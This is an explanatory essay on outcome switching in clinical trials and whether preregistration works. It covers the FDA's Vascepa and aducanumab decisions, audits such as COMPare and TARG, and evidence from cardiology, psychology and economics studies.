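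Vascepa proved effective in REDUCE-IT. In the trial, 17% of patients on the drug had a heart attack, stroke or other event in the primary outcome, compared with 22% on placebo (Bhatt and colleagues, 2019, *Cardiovascular Risk Reduction with Icosapent Ethyl for Hypertriglyceridemia*). In November 2019, the committee that had rejected the wider use voted 16 to 0 to recommend approval for a cardiovascular use (Brennan, 2019, *FDA Advisory Committee Votes Unanimously in Favor of Expanding Amarin’s Vascepa Label*). The FDA approved that use the next month.

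The placebo was a mineral oil that might have interfered with patients' statins, making Vascepa look better. FDA staff, quoted by BioPharma Dive, estimated that the rise in "bad" cholesterol on placebo would have increased cardiovascular risk by only about 3%.

The FDA still had reason not to trust triglycerides. Three drugs had lowered them without a demonstrated benefit and only one had lowered them with a demonstrated benefit, so a fall in triglycerides was a poor guide to which drugs would help. The agency acknowledged in its approval statement, quoted in AJMC's *FDA Approves Vascepa as Add-on Therapy to Reduce CV Risk*, that nobody completely understood how Vascepa worked. But its caution also meant that some patients who might have benefited went without the drug for six years.

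### Aducanumab: when the regulator changes the test

Biogen's drug aducanumab is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. The company ran two identically designed trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, with more than 1,600 patients each. Patients received a high dose, a low dose or placebo. The primary outcome was the change after 78 weeks on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning.

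The plan included an interim analysis for futility, which assumed that the two trials would have similar results. In March 2019 this analysis indicated that neither trial was likely to succeed, and Biogen stopped both. But when Biogen's statisticians added data that had come in after the analysis's cut-off, the two trials' results diverged. *Two Randomized Phase 3 Studies of Aducanumab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* (Budd Haeberlein et al., 2022) reports the final figures for the primary outcome.

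| | High dose compared with placebo | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EMERGE | 0.39 points less decline (22%) | 0.012 |
| ENGAGE | 0.03 points more decline | 0.83 |

Biogen argued that EMERGE's result was right and that ENGAGE was flawed. Partway through the trials, an amendment had raised the target dose for patients with a particular gene variant. Because ENGAGE had recruited faster, fewer of its patients received the full dose for long enough. This explanation is plausible, but Biogen proposed it after seeing the results, and it does not easily account for ENGAGE's low-dose group doing slightly better than its high-dose group.

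The FDA traditionally expects two convincing trials. If a drug does nothing, each trial has a 2.5% chance of a significant result in its favour, so the chance that both succeed is 0.025², or 1 in 1,600. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.975² ≈ 4.9%,

or about 1 in 20. A sponsor who may explain away whichever trial fails therefore faces a test about 80 times easier for a useless drug to pass. (The second dose makes it easier still.)

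The FDA's clinical reviewers found EMERGE highly persuasive, but its statistical reviewer thought the evidence fell short. In November 2020 the agency asked its advisers whether EMERGE could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no, one was uncertain and nobody said yes. They objected to setting ENGAGE aside because of analyses chosen after the results were known. Some also worried about unblinding, because about 35% of patients on the high dose developed a type of brain swelling, compared with fewer than 3% on placebo. Patients whose doctors found the swelling could guess that they were on the drug, and this could affect the primary outcome, which depended on interviews with patients and their carers.

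In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab anyway, but on the basis of a surrogate measure, the amount of amyloid in the brain. It used accelerated approval, which allows a drug for a serious disease to be approved if it improves a surrogate "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. Scans of a subset of patients in both trials had shown that amyloid fell. Patrizia Cavazzoni, who ran the FDA's drug centre, acknowledged that the data left it uncertain whether patients benefited, but argued that the reduction in amyloid was consistent and that patients with a fatal disease needed options. The agency required Biogen to run another trial to confirm the benefit.

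The advisers hadn't voted on whether amyloid could serve this purpose. At their meeting, an FDA official had told them the agency was not using it as a surrogate for efficacy. Three of them resigned after the approval.

The FDA announced what it was doing and why, so this wasn't outcome switching. But the ANCHOR decision rested on a reason that would have held without the trial's own results, and the aducanumab decision does much worse on that test. The FDA turned to amyloid only after one trial had succeeded on the primary outcome and the other had failed. It had known the planned primary outcome from the start but still accepted another. Because the plans were published, everyone could see the change, and the advisers could object to it so precisely. A rule written in 2015 for what to do if the two trials disagreed would have left the agency less discretion.

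The choice of surrogate looks somewhat better in hindsight. Lecanemab, a later amyloid-clearing antibody, met its primary outcome on the same 18-point scale, and the FDA gave it full approval in 2023. Its success makes it more plausible that removing amyloid can slow the disease, but doesn't establish whether aducanumab does so.

Few patients ever took aducanumab. In 2022 Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, restricted coverage of drugs approved on this basis to patients in clinical trials. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug, saying it was moving resources elsewhere and had no new concerns about safety or efficacy. It also ended the confirmatory trial, which therefore won't establish whether aducanumab slows the disease.

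## Audits comparing published trials with their registered outcomes

Investigators who switch a trial's outcomes usually don't say so in the journal article, so someone has to compare the article with the plan to find the change. Researchers have now done this for several thousand trials. The FDA, by contrast, announced the change when it approved aducanumab on a measure other than the planned one.

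### How an audit works

*COMPare*, a project based at Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, compared the outcomes reported in trial articles with those specified before the trials began. For each trial, the team looked for a protocol dated before the start, or a later one with a change log that let them work out the original outcomes. If they found neither, they used the last archived version of the registry entry from before the trial began. They searched the article and its appendices for every outcome listed in that document, and noted any outcome in the article that wasn't listed. A second researcher checked the work and a senior academic repeated it. One trial could take from one to seven hours.

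The auditor then classifies each difference. Prieto and colleagues describe five types of discrepancy in a primary outcome: the article may demote it, omit it, introduce a new one, promote a secondary outcome, or report the same measure at a different time. In the invented knee-pill trial, the paper that reported sleep first and pain near the end would contain a promotion and a demotion. The paper that kept pain but used week 8 would contain a change of timing. Leaving out nine patients would not count as a discrepancy under this scheme because it changes the analysis, not the outcome.

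Auditors disagree about how serious some changes are. *Outcome switching in randomized controlled oncology trials reporting on surrogate endpoints* (2017) classifies a reworded primary outcome as a minor switch, but even a small change in wording can determine whether a result is significant. In the TRIGGER transfusion trial, changing only the time limit in the definition of further bleeding turned a non-significant result into a significant one.

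### Danish protocols and American registry entries

Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues carried out one of the first large audits, *Empirical evidence for selective reporting of outcomes in randomized trials* (2004). They used protocols from the paper files of two Danish ethics committees because the trials had been approved in 1994 and 1995, before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. They found 102 trials that had been published in journals, with a total of 3,736 outcomes.

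Chan and colleagues compared trial protocols with the published articles. In 82 trials, the protocol or the article named a primary outcome, and 51 of these trials (62%) had a major discrepancy. The article demoted a planned primary outcome in 26 trials and omitted one in 20. In 11 trials, it added a primary outcome that the protocol had never mentioned. The comparison was fairly generous to investigators because it used the latest version of each protocol and accepted formal amendments. Only two trials had formally amended a primary outcome.

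They also checked whether the results influenced reporting. The odds that an article would report a measure of benefit fully, with enough data to pool it with similar studies, were 2.4 times as high if the result was statistically significant. For harms the odds were 4.7 times as high, but only 18 trials could contribute to that estimate, and its confidence interval runs from 1.8 to 12.

Chan and colleagues asked the investigators whether they had left out any outcomes. Of the 49 who replied, 42 said no, although all 42 had done so. Investigators on 23 trials later gave reasons for omitting measures of benefit, and seven of them cited a lack of statistical significance, in effect admitting to selective reporting.

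Mathieu and colleagues (2009) ran a similar audit using registry entries. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, they examined 323 trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology published in 2008. Investigators had never registered 28% of them, had registered 14% only after the trial ended, and had registered another 12% without an adequate description of the primary outcome. That left 147 trials to audit. According to Prieto and colleagues, 46 of these (31%) had a discrepancy in the primary outcome. Mathieu and colleagues could determine the direction of the discrepancy in 23 cases, and in 19 it favoured a significant result.

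The fall from 62% to 31% is not good evidence of improvement. The Danish audit used full protocols, which give an auditor more to compare. The later audit had to exclude more than half its sample, including every trial whose investigators had ignored registration, and those investigators were probably less careful about outcomes too.

### What dozens of audits add up to

The TARG Meta-Research Group pooled the results of 70 audits, covering 6,314 studies, in *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023). The group estimated that 29% to 37% of studies have at least one discrepancy in a primary outcome and 50% to 75% have at least one in a secondary outcome.

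Those ranges describe the average, and single audits vary much more. By the group's calculation, a new audit of primary outcomes could be expected to find a rate anywhere from 10% to 68%. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, a review from 2015, includes one audit that found no discrepancies in 66 trials and another that found them in 23 out of 25. The TARG group tested whether the field, the type of plan or the year of the audit explained the variation, and found no clear effect of any of them. (Whether registration has made positive findings rarer is a separate question, which these audits weren't designed to answer.)

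The pooled figure of about a third includes changes that authors declared, so it isn't a rate of outcome switching. Of the 89 articles in the TARG review, 57 didn't record how many studies had declared their changes. In the articles with usable data, between 4% and 19% of studies with a discrepancy disclosed one, which suggests that disclosure is uncommon.

The evidence that investigators change outcomes in order to favour significant results is weaker than it first appears. The TARG group estimates that between 49% and 66% of discrepancies favoured statistically significant results. These figures can't simply be compared with 50%, because the share expected without bias depends on the mix of changes and on how many outcomes were significant to begin with, which auditors often can't find out. Auditors usually say that a change favours significance if it removes or demotes a non-significant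 primary outcome, or adds a significant one. If 30% of all outcomes in a field were significant and investigators chose which ones to change at random, 70% of their demotions and 30% of their additions would appear to favour significance. The odds ratios from the Danish trials are better evidence of bias, because they compare significant and non-significant outcomes within the same trial.

More recent audits have found similar rates. Prieto and colleagues cite a 2019 audit in which a third of 389 trials had changed a registered primary outcome, and the audit of COVID-19 trials described earlier found differences in about half of its trials.

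*Outcome switching in cohort studies of interventions* applies the method to cohort studies, in which investigators follow people who receive different treatments but don't assign the treatments. It covers 124 studies registered on ClinicalTrials.gov between 2014 and 2016, within a month of starting, and published by 2024. Sixty of them (48%) had switched a primary outcome, and only two explained why. Excluding outcomes left out of the published paper, the switch favoured a significant result in 44 of 57 studies.

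Only 30 of the 124 registry entries defined the primary outcome completely, giving the variable, the metric, the statistic for summarising each group and the time point. Vague entries can hide a change of primary outcome, so the 48% may be too low. US registration law covers only trials that assign treatments, so most of these investigators presumably registered by choice, and unregistered studies could well be worse.

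### COMPare and its 58 letters

The *COMPare* team wanted to correct individual articles, whereas most audits only publish a percentage. They checked every trial published between 19 October and 30 November 2015 in five leading journals: the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), *The Lancet*, *JAMA*, the *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine*. Whenever they found an undeclared discrepancy, they wrote to the journal within its deadline for letters, which was as short as two weeks.

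The team judged the articles against CONSORT, a reporting guideline whose list of endorsers included all five journals. Under the version then in force, authors were supposed to define their prespecified outcomes completely and to report "any changes to trial outcomes after the trial commenced, with reasons". The team therefore counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the article disclosed the change, and did not judge whether the reason was sound.

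| | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Secondary outcomes correctly reported | Undeclared additions per trial | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 15 of 49 | 6.4 | 5 of 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 26 of 36 | 8.3 | 2 of 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 78 of 111 | 4.1 | 0 of 11 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 141 of 218 | 8.0 | 16 of 20 |
| NEJM | 22 | 27 of 28 | 190 of 404 | 2.9 | 0 of 20 |
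| All | 67 | 74 of 97 (76%) | 450 of 818 (55%) | 5.4 | 23 of 58 (40%) |

The team judged that 58 of the 67 trials (87%) needed a letter. This is the project's best-known figure but its least informative, because a single missing secondary outcome was enough to require a letter. The average trial had 12 secondary outcomes, and if each had an independent 95% chance of being reported, 46% of trials would still miss at least one. In NEJM, for example, all but one of the primary outcomes were reported correctly, yet 20 of the 22 trials needed letters. A more useful figure for judging whether a trial's main result is the one its investigators planned is that 13 of the 67 trials (19%) had at least one primary outcome that was not reported anywhere.

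Of the 58 letters, the journals published 23, with a median delay of 99 days. The *BMJ* and *Annals* put theirs online at once, and *Annals* also printed two. *The Lancet* had no online comments and took 150 days on average, presumably after many of the trial's readers had lost interest. The *BMJ* formally corrected the outcomes of one trial, the only such correction among the 58. Goldacre (2016), in *Where does Annals of Internal Medicine stand on outcome switching?*, cited this correction as best practice, although the *BMJ* didn't correct a second trial with similar problems.

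### The journals and trialists reply

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues published their correspondence with NEJM. Their first letter concerned a trial of nicotinamide, a form of vitamin B3, for preventing skin cancer. The investigators had registered ten secondary outcomes, and the article reported four. A deputy editor replied that the journal was short of space for letters and had never required authors to comply with CONSORT. The journal sent identical replies to four later letters, saying its editors had found no "clinically meaningful discrepancies" serious enough to correct.

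A companion paper, also called *COMPare*, analyses replies from 20 teams of trial investigators, 16 of them in *The Lancet*. Many of the investigators' objections overlapped with the editors'.

The *Annals* editors said that early registry entries were often outdated, vague or wrong, and that they relied mainly on protocols. One team of trialists complained that the audit was catching researchers who had only made small omissions when they registered. They had a point, because a careless registry entry can create a discrepancy even when nobody switched outcomes. *COMPare* found one trial with three different sets of outcomes in two registries and a protocol, all from about the same time.

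But poor registry entries can't explain most of the problem. The Danish audit didn't use registries and found more discrepancies than most audits that did. The *COMPare* team also preferred protocols and used registry entries only as a fallback, but none of the five *Annals* trials had a public protocol from before the trial began. *Annals* had described one protocol as available on request, but when the team asked, the drug company Gilead replied that it was confidential. *Annals* corrected its statement. In April 2016 it began requiring authors to submit protocols for publication, a change it said it had already planned.

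CONSORT permits changes to planned outcomes and asks only that authors disclose them. The *Annals* editors were therefore right that planned outcomes sometimes turn out to be poor ones, and that prespecification "is not an altar at which to worship", but this didn't answer the complaint. In its own study, the team added two outcomes that weren't in its protocol and labelled them as additions. NEJM's reply that it didn't require compliance with CONSORT was stronger, though a reader who saw the journal on CONSORT's list would have assumed that it did.

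The PATHWAY-2 investigators, who tested drugs for stubborn high blood pressure, made the better argument that they had published their statistical analysis plan and listed all their outcomes before unblinding. *COMPare* replied that CONSORT counts changes from the start of the trial. Both were right, but the audit treats changes made before and after unblinding alike, although the earlier ones are much less worrying. Still, the article should have mentioned the change, because readers could not otherwise tell when it happened. PATHWAY-2 also had conflicting lists of outcomes on ClinicalTrials.gov in February and July 2015, and a third in its June protocol, which makes it hard to say what the plan was.

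**Disputed classifications.** NEJM gave journalists two documents listing nine supposed errors in the team's assessments. The team rejected all nine, and its most detailed example supports its position. A trial of a hepatitis C drug had planned to test for the virus four weeks after treatment ended, but the editors pointed to a result in the article from the fourth week of treatment.

The trialists found two genuine errors among the 756 discrepancies the audit team had recorded. *COMPare* presents this as an error rate of 0.26%, but that figure is a minimum, because only 20 trial teams replied in print and the investigators of the 31 trials in *NEJM* and *JAMA* had no published letter to answer.

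Another dispute was about how to count outcomes. One *BMJ* trial had measured depression and anxiety at several points over two years without registering any of those times. The auditors counted each measure at each time as a separate outcome, which contributed to a tally of 21 undeclared additions. The trialists thought this exaggerated the problem, and they were at least partly right. Auditors do need to track time points, because an investigator who measures an outcome at seven of them can report only the best result. But when an article reports all seven, counting them separately inflates the average of 5.4 additions per trial. That average also doesn't distinguish an article that reports everything from one that adds only a single favorable result.

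*NEJM* and *JAMA* both said that articles were too short to include every outcome. The COMPare team replied that the same articles included new ones. That reply is fair for the five journals together but weaker for *NEJM*. Its articles each added about three undeclared outcomes and failed to report nearly ten planned secondary outcomes correctly, so cutting the additions would not have made enough room. A better reply is that online appendices have no such limit, and the team accepted any outcome it found in one.

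NEJM also argued that interested readers could compare the documents themselves. This argument was stronger for NEJM than for the other journals, because 19 of its 22 trials had a public protocol dated before the trial began. But few doctors will spend an afternoon checking one article, and most probably assume that the journal has done it.

The editors of both NEJM and *Annals* said that the discrepancies they reviewed didn't change what the trials had shown. They may have been right in many cases. The audit team had not tried to work out whether any conclusions would change, and conceded that probably not all of them would. But the editors asked readers to accept their judgement without explaining it, and public plans are meant to let readers judge for themselves.

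Eight teams of trialists clearly acknowledged a specific discrepancy. *COMPare* compares this with all 58 trials, but a fairer comparison is with the 20 teams that replied. Three teams apologised for not updating the registry to match the article, but that update would have hidden the discrepancy from anyone who didn't look at earlier versions of the registry entry.

### What an audit can't detect

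An audit can show that two documents differ, but not why. One team told *The Lancet* that it had left a planned outcome, assisted vaginal delivery, out of its analysis plan by mistake. To an outside reader, such a mistake looks the same as hiding an unfavourable result. Surveys that ask authors for their reasons help a little. In *Identifying outcome reporting bias in randomised trials on PubMed*, authors most often said they had omitted measures of benefit because of limited space, lack of clinical importance or lack of statistical significance. Omitting an outcome because it wasn't statistically significant is plainly selective. Omitting one as clinically unimportant may be too, if it came to seem unimportant only after the results were disappointing.

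Commercial motives don't explain the pattern well either. In the TARG review, industry-funded studies were somewhat less likely to have a discrepancy than other studies. This doesn't show that companies report more honestly, since they may simply employ people to keep their registry entries and articles consistent.

It is also hard to tell how far switching distorts the evidence about treatments. Prieto and colleagues report that the 2019 audit of 389 trials found larger treatment effects in those that had changed their primary outcome. Investigators choosing flattering outcomes could explain this, but trials that change their outcomes may differ in other ways, such as size or quality. To measure the distortion directly, an auditor would need the results for the dropped outcomes, which are often unpublished. Trials that never reached a journal are missing altogether. Of the 274 Danish protocols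 for randomised trials, 172 led to no published article, because the trial never started, never finished or was never published.

Finally, investigators may have changed their outcomes before registering the trial. *Is Mandatory Prospective Trial Registration Working to Prevent Publication of Unregistered Trials* (2015) covered five psychiatry journals that required registration before enrolment. Of 160 registered trials, 61 had registered late, 30 of them by at least a year. By then the investigators of an open-label trial could have a fair idea of which outcomes were going well. If they registered only those, the article would match the registry entry and an auditor would find no discrepancy. Auditors can avoid this by accepting only plans dated before the trial began, as the *COMPare* team did. But of the 80 articles in the TARG review that checked outcomes, 51 did not clearly separate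 trials registered in advance from those registered late.

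## Whether prespecification changes what studies report

Audits count how often published trials depart from their plans, but they can't show what investigators would have reported without a plan. To learn that, researchers have to compare studies that had public plans with similar studies that didn't. They have tried this with heart trials, psychology experiments and economics papers, but each time the two groups also differed in other ways. One team avoided this problem by randomising how journals checked trials, although it didn't randomise whether investigators registered them.

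### Heart trials before and after 2000

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, collected the large trials funded by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Each trial tested a drug or dietary supplement for cardiovascular disease in adults and cost more than $500,000 a year. They sorted the 55 trials by publication date and recalculated the result for each primary outcome.

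| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Significant benefit | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

A fall that large would rarely occur by chance (p = 0.0005). Investigators had registered all 25 later trials on ClinicalTrials.gov before publishing, but none of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin suggest that registration may have stopped investigators from picking whichever outcome had the best result.

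The later trials offer some support for this. In 12 of the 25, a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome improved significantly. If the investigators had been free to make those measures their primary outcomes, 12 to 14 trials (48% to 56%) could have claimed a benefit, depending on whether the 12 include the two that succeeded anyway. That is close to the earlier rate, so outcome switching could have produced the earlier successes, but this doesn't show that it did.

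The timing doesn't fit the theory well. According to *Update on the clinical trial landscape* (Gresham, Meinert and colleagues, 2022), ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before then. Many of those investigators must have chosen their outcomes before there was a public registry. Registering partway through could still have restrained them when they wrote up the results, but it can't have shaped the original design.

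Kaplan and Irvin checked several other explanations. About 60% of trials in both periods used a placebo, so the later trials didn't test treatments against stronger comparators. Industry influence doesn't fit either, because companies had contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, which one would expect to make favorable results more common.

Better standard care is harder to dismiss as an explanation. If patients already receive good treatment, a new drug has less left to improve. Kaplan and Irvin reply that trials against an active treatment had similar results to trials against placebo, but this is a weak reply because patients on placebo also benefit from modern care. Two of the trials with no significant effect, ACCORD-Lipid and AIM-HIGH, tested a second drug in patients already taking a statin. Kaplan and Irvin accept that improved care could explain the trend.

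The later trials also measured different outcomes. Ten of the 17 early successes were on surrogates such as blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery, whereas most of the later trials counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events. This change does not fully explain the drop in successes, because among trials judged on clinical events, roughly 7 of 14 early ones showed a benefit, compared with 1 of 21 later ones.

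Registration may partly explain why reported results changed around 2000. But the NHLBI also became directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, after leaving most of the earlier ones to outside investigators, and the 25 later results came from only 19 grants. Kaplan and Irvin state that their design can't establish a cause.

### Accepting a study before its results

A before-and-after comparison can be confounded by other changes over the same years. In psychology, researchers can instead compare two kinds of article published in the same era.

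Editors decide whether to publish a registered report after reviewers have assessed the study's plan, instead of waiting for the results as they normally do. This review resembles the FDA's special protocol assessment, but the researchers get a commitment to publish.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

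The 96% is suspicious even without the comparison. If psychologists ran studies with 80% power and every one of their hypotheses was true, only 80% of results would be positive. To reach 96% without any selection, they would need to be right almost every time and have power of about 96% as well. The registered reports' figure is easier to believe. If a share *t* of the hypotheses is true, power is 80%, and false hypotheses produce a positive result 5% of the time, then

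0.80*t* + 0.05(1 − *t*) = 0.44,

which gives *t* = 0.52. Researchers who were right about half the time would produce that result with nothing hidden. (The real power of these studies may have been quite different.)

So the ordinary papers had probably been filtered, either by researchers who reported only what worked or by journals that rejected the rest. But requiring everyone to use registered reports wouldn't necessarily cut the rate of positive results by 52 percentage points, because researchers choose the format, and those who choose it may be testing different ideas. Someone who doubts a famous finding has good reason to want a guarantee of publication before trying to repeat it, while someone with a safe hypothesis may not bother. Scheel and colleagues say only that reduced bias is a plausible factor in the difference.

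A fairer test would match each registered report with an ordinary paper on a similar question. In *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, O'Mahony (2023) set out to build a database of such matches and noted that there was still relatively little evidence on whether the format was working as intended.

Even if the format caused the whole gap, it combines a plan, outside review and a promise to publish, and any of these might be responsible. Unlike the other two, the promise reduces the motive for selective reporting instead of making it harder. It should work well on academics who need publications, but a drug company with a failed pill would gain little from it because finding a journal isn't its problem.

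### A registry entry or a full plan

Economics trials offer a chance to separate the effect of registration from that of a full analysis plan. The American Economic Association's registry asks for only a few details about a trial and lets researchers attach a full plan. Only some do, but all of them can write in their papers that they registered.

Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. (P-hacking means adjusting an analysis, or choosing among several, until the p-value looks good.) They classified 83 of the articles as preregistered, 44 of them with an analysis plan.

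They couldn't see whether anyone had p-hacked, so they looked for signs of it in the results. One method, the caliper test, compares how many results fall just on either side of the threshold for statistical significance. An excess on the significant side suggests that researchers p-hacked to reach significance, or that journals preferred significant results. The widest range they compared ran from a p-value of about 0.14 down to about 0.014. The knee-pill company's two publishable results, with p-values of 0.02 and 0.03, would both fall within it.

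Preregistration alone made no detectable difference. Results in preregistered articles were 2 percentage points less likely to be statistically significant, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.449). A second method estimates how much more likely a significant result is to be published than a non-significant one.

| Trials | Estimated publication advantage of a significant result |
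|---|---|
| Not preregistered | 1.67 times |
| All preregistered | 1.65 times |
| Preregistered without an analysis plan | 2.09 times |
| Preregistered with an analysis plan | 1.38 times |

Trials with and without a plan also differed in the caliper test. At the 5% threshold, the share of results that were just significant was about 10 percentage points lower in articles with a plan, but there was no difference at the 10% threshold.

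The contents and timing of the registrations help explain why registration alone would do so little. Some entries listed outcomes as vague as "health outcomes" rather than a specific measure such as the incidence of cardiac arrest. About a third of the results in preregistered articles concerned outcomes that weren't in the registration, and eight articles contained no registered outcome. Brodeur and colleagues also counted a trial as preregistered if the researchers registered it before it ended, and only 29 of the 83 were registered before they began.

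The evidence for detailed plans is weaker than the table suggests. Trials with a plan looked better than preregistered trials without one, but in the caliper tests they did not differ significantly from trials that were not preregistered. Perhaps the 39 articles that registered without a plan were unusually bad, for instance because some researchers wanted the credential without being bound by a plan. When Brodeur and colleagues sorted the registrations into specific and vague ones, the caliper test showed no clear difference at the 5% threshold either, although one would expect a difference if detail alone explained why trials with a plan looked better.

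The comparison involving plans was also not in their own preregistered plan. They added it after seminar audiences and colleagues suggested it, and they call it exploratory. They warn that making plans compulsory might not make researchers more careful, because those who now write plans voluntarily may already be the careful ones.

Brodeur and colleagues cite two similar studies of registration requirements in medicine, with different results. Fang and colleagues (2015) compared published p-values before and after medical journals began requiring registration, and found no change near the significance thresholds. Oostrom (2022) found that registration requirements reduced sponsorship bias, the tendency for a drug to look better when its maker pays for the trial. Both findings could be right, since a company can bias a trial without producing a cluster of p-values just under 0.05.

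### Showing reviewers the registered outcomes

The cleanest test would randomly assign some investigators to register their studies and forbid the others from doing so, but that would be illegal for most drug trials. Researchers can still randomise what happens to a registration after it is filed.

Peer reviewers can catch a switched outcome before it is published, but most don't check the trial's registry entry. In the survey *Use of Trial Register Information during the Peer Review Process*, only a third of the 676 respondents who had recently reviewed a clinical trial report had examined the registry entry. Those who hadn't mostly said it was difficult or inconvenient to access. Of the reviewers who found discrepancies, 89% mentioned them in their comments and 20% advised the editor to reject the paper. This suggests that giving every reviewer the registry information would be an easy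 way to catch more switched outcomes.

Jones, Adams and colleagues (2022) tested giving peer reviewers a data sheet about a trial's registration in the PRE-REPORT study, described in *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End Points of Randomized Trials*. Thirteen medical journals took part for a year from November 2018. Each began with its usual procedures and then switched, in random order, to sending reviewers the sheet (a stepped-wedge design). The sheet told reviewers whether and when the investigators had registered the trial, when enrolment began, and what the registered primary outcome was at that point. Editors could also see the sheet. Nobody told the reviewers that they were in a study.

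The study covered 419 manuscripts, and the journals published 173 of them. Two assessors, who didn't know whether the reviewers had received a sheet, judged whether each published primary outcome matched one that the investigators had clearly defined in the registry before enrolment.

| | Usual review | Review with data sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Manuscripts | 243 | 176 |
| Published | 105 (43%) | 68 (39%) |
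| Published with a matching primary outcome | 40 of 105 (38%) | 27 of 68 (40%) |

The sheet had no detectable effect. A statistical model suited to the staggered design estimated that it lowered the matching rate by 6 points, with a 90% confidence interval from a 27-point fall to a 15-point rise, so an improvement of 10 points is still possible. But about 60% of the published trials still failed the test even though the reviewers had the facts.

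Part of the reason is that peer review came too late to fix many of the trials. Of the 173 published trials, 49 had registered late and 7 had never registered. Authors can't register on time after the fact, so the only remedy a reviewer could seek was rejection. Among the 117 published trials that had registered on time, 67 (57%) had a published outcome that matched the registered one. Some of the other 50 presumably had registry entries too vague to match anything, which also can't be fixed at peer review. For the rest, reviewers could have asked the authors to restore the registered outcome, but either they seldom asked or editors and authors seldom acted on the request.

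Jones and colleagues conclude that their results don't support using the sheet in this way. The trial is the strongest evidence here because it was randomised, but it tested only whether journals would enforce registrations better if reviewers could see them. It provides little evidence on whether registration itself changes what investigators do.

### The case against preregistration

Szollosi and colleagues (2020), in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, argue that preregistration addresses the wrong problem because it can't repair a weak theory. A statistical test is informative about a theory only if the theory implies the prediction being tested. Suppose a psychologist holds that tired people make worse decisions, and predicts that they will score lower on a puzzle. Many other theories predict the same thing, and if the score doesn't drop, the psychologist can say that the puzzle didn't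 involve the right kind of decision. Registering the prediction in advance fixes neither problem. Szollosi and colleagues also see little reason to expect that writing plans will lead researchers to better theories.

They are right about that, and medicine has a similar problem. Amarin's ANCHOR trial met its planned primary outcome, but the FDA still didn't know whether the drug would prevent heart attacks. However, the argument shows only that preregistration isn't sufficient. A trial comparing pain in patients on a pill with pain in patients on placebo needs very little theory, and a company can still cheat by choosing the analysis afterwards. Even in psychology, a bad theory is easier to abandon when its failed predictions stay on the record.

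A more practical complaint is that plans penalise sensible adaptation. Brodeur and colleagues, who favour plans, acknowledge that participants may drop out in large numbers or fail to take up the treatment. They also note that better data or statistical methods may become available, and that researchers may learn something during the trial that makes the original analysis look naive. Plans also take a long time to write well, which is hardest on junior researchers and those without assistants.

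The usual reply is that researchers may depart from a plan as long as they say so. Brodeur and colleagues want readers to know which parts of an article weren't preregistered so that they can treat those parts as exploratory. They also describe a suggestion by Banerjee and colleagues (2020) that researchers publish a short report giving the planned results as far as possible, along with a full paper that doesn't have to follow the plan. This would preserve the planned analysis without requiring researchers to present it as the best one.

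That deals with the complaint only if readers and editors don't penalise researchers for honest departures from their plans. The evidence on whether plans reduce a paper's chances of publication is mixed. Brodeur and colleagues cite a study by Ofosu and Posner (2020), which found that experimental working papers in economics with analysis plans were slightly less likely to be published, but more likely to appear in one of the top five journals. Medical investigators have an advantage because they can revise a plan using masked data before unblinding, whereas a behavioural economist running a programme in villages often knows from the start who received it.

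Researchers who support preregistration can also misreport what they preregistered. In 2023, Protzko and colleagues published *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, which reported that several laboratories had repeated one another's new findings with unusual success. They credited practices that included large samples and preregistration. The article stated that the team had preregistered its analyses, but Bak-Coleman and Devezer compared it with the project's records and found that the team had not preregistered the analyses behind the claim in the title. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the article in September 2024, citing this among other problems.

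The retraction removes a piece of evidence that these practices work, but it doesn't show that they fail. It also shows the risk of taking the word "preregistered" on trust. The article passed peer review with the false statement in it, and two outsiders found the error by checking.

### Detail, early review and checking

The level of detail in a plan probably matters most, because neither reviewers nor auditors can hold anyone to a plan that says "health outcomes". The economics data fit this view but aren't enough to establish it. The TRIGGER transfusion trial provides better evidence, since results for the same patients varied widely with the definition of "further bleeding". Differences between researchers who choose to write plans and those who don't can't explain that variation.

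Independent review before the results are known has the largest difference in its favour, 96% against 44%, but also the most obvious selection problem. There is reason to think some of the effect is real, because a reviewer who sees a vague outcome before the study starts can insist on a precise one, whereas the reviewers in PRE-REPORT saw it after the data had been collected. Nobody knows how much of the benefit would remain without the promise to publish.

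Checking afterwards has the worst result, but PRE-REPORT tested a very light version of it. Reading a data sheet takes a few minutes, while a *COMPare* audit could take hours. In *Discrepancy review* (2022), a team tried a more serious version by giving two journals extra peer reviewers specifically to compare each manuscript with its registration and look for undisclosed differences. They checked 18 manuscripts at *Nicotine and Tobacco Research* and three at the *European Journal of Personality*, and the manuscripts' authors dealt with most of their comments. Authors have a strong reason to cooperate at that stage, because the journal hasn't yet accepted the paper.

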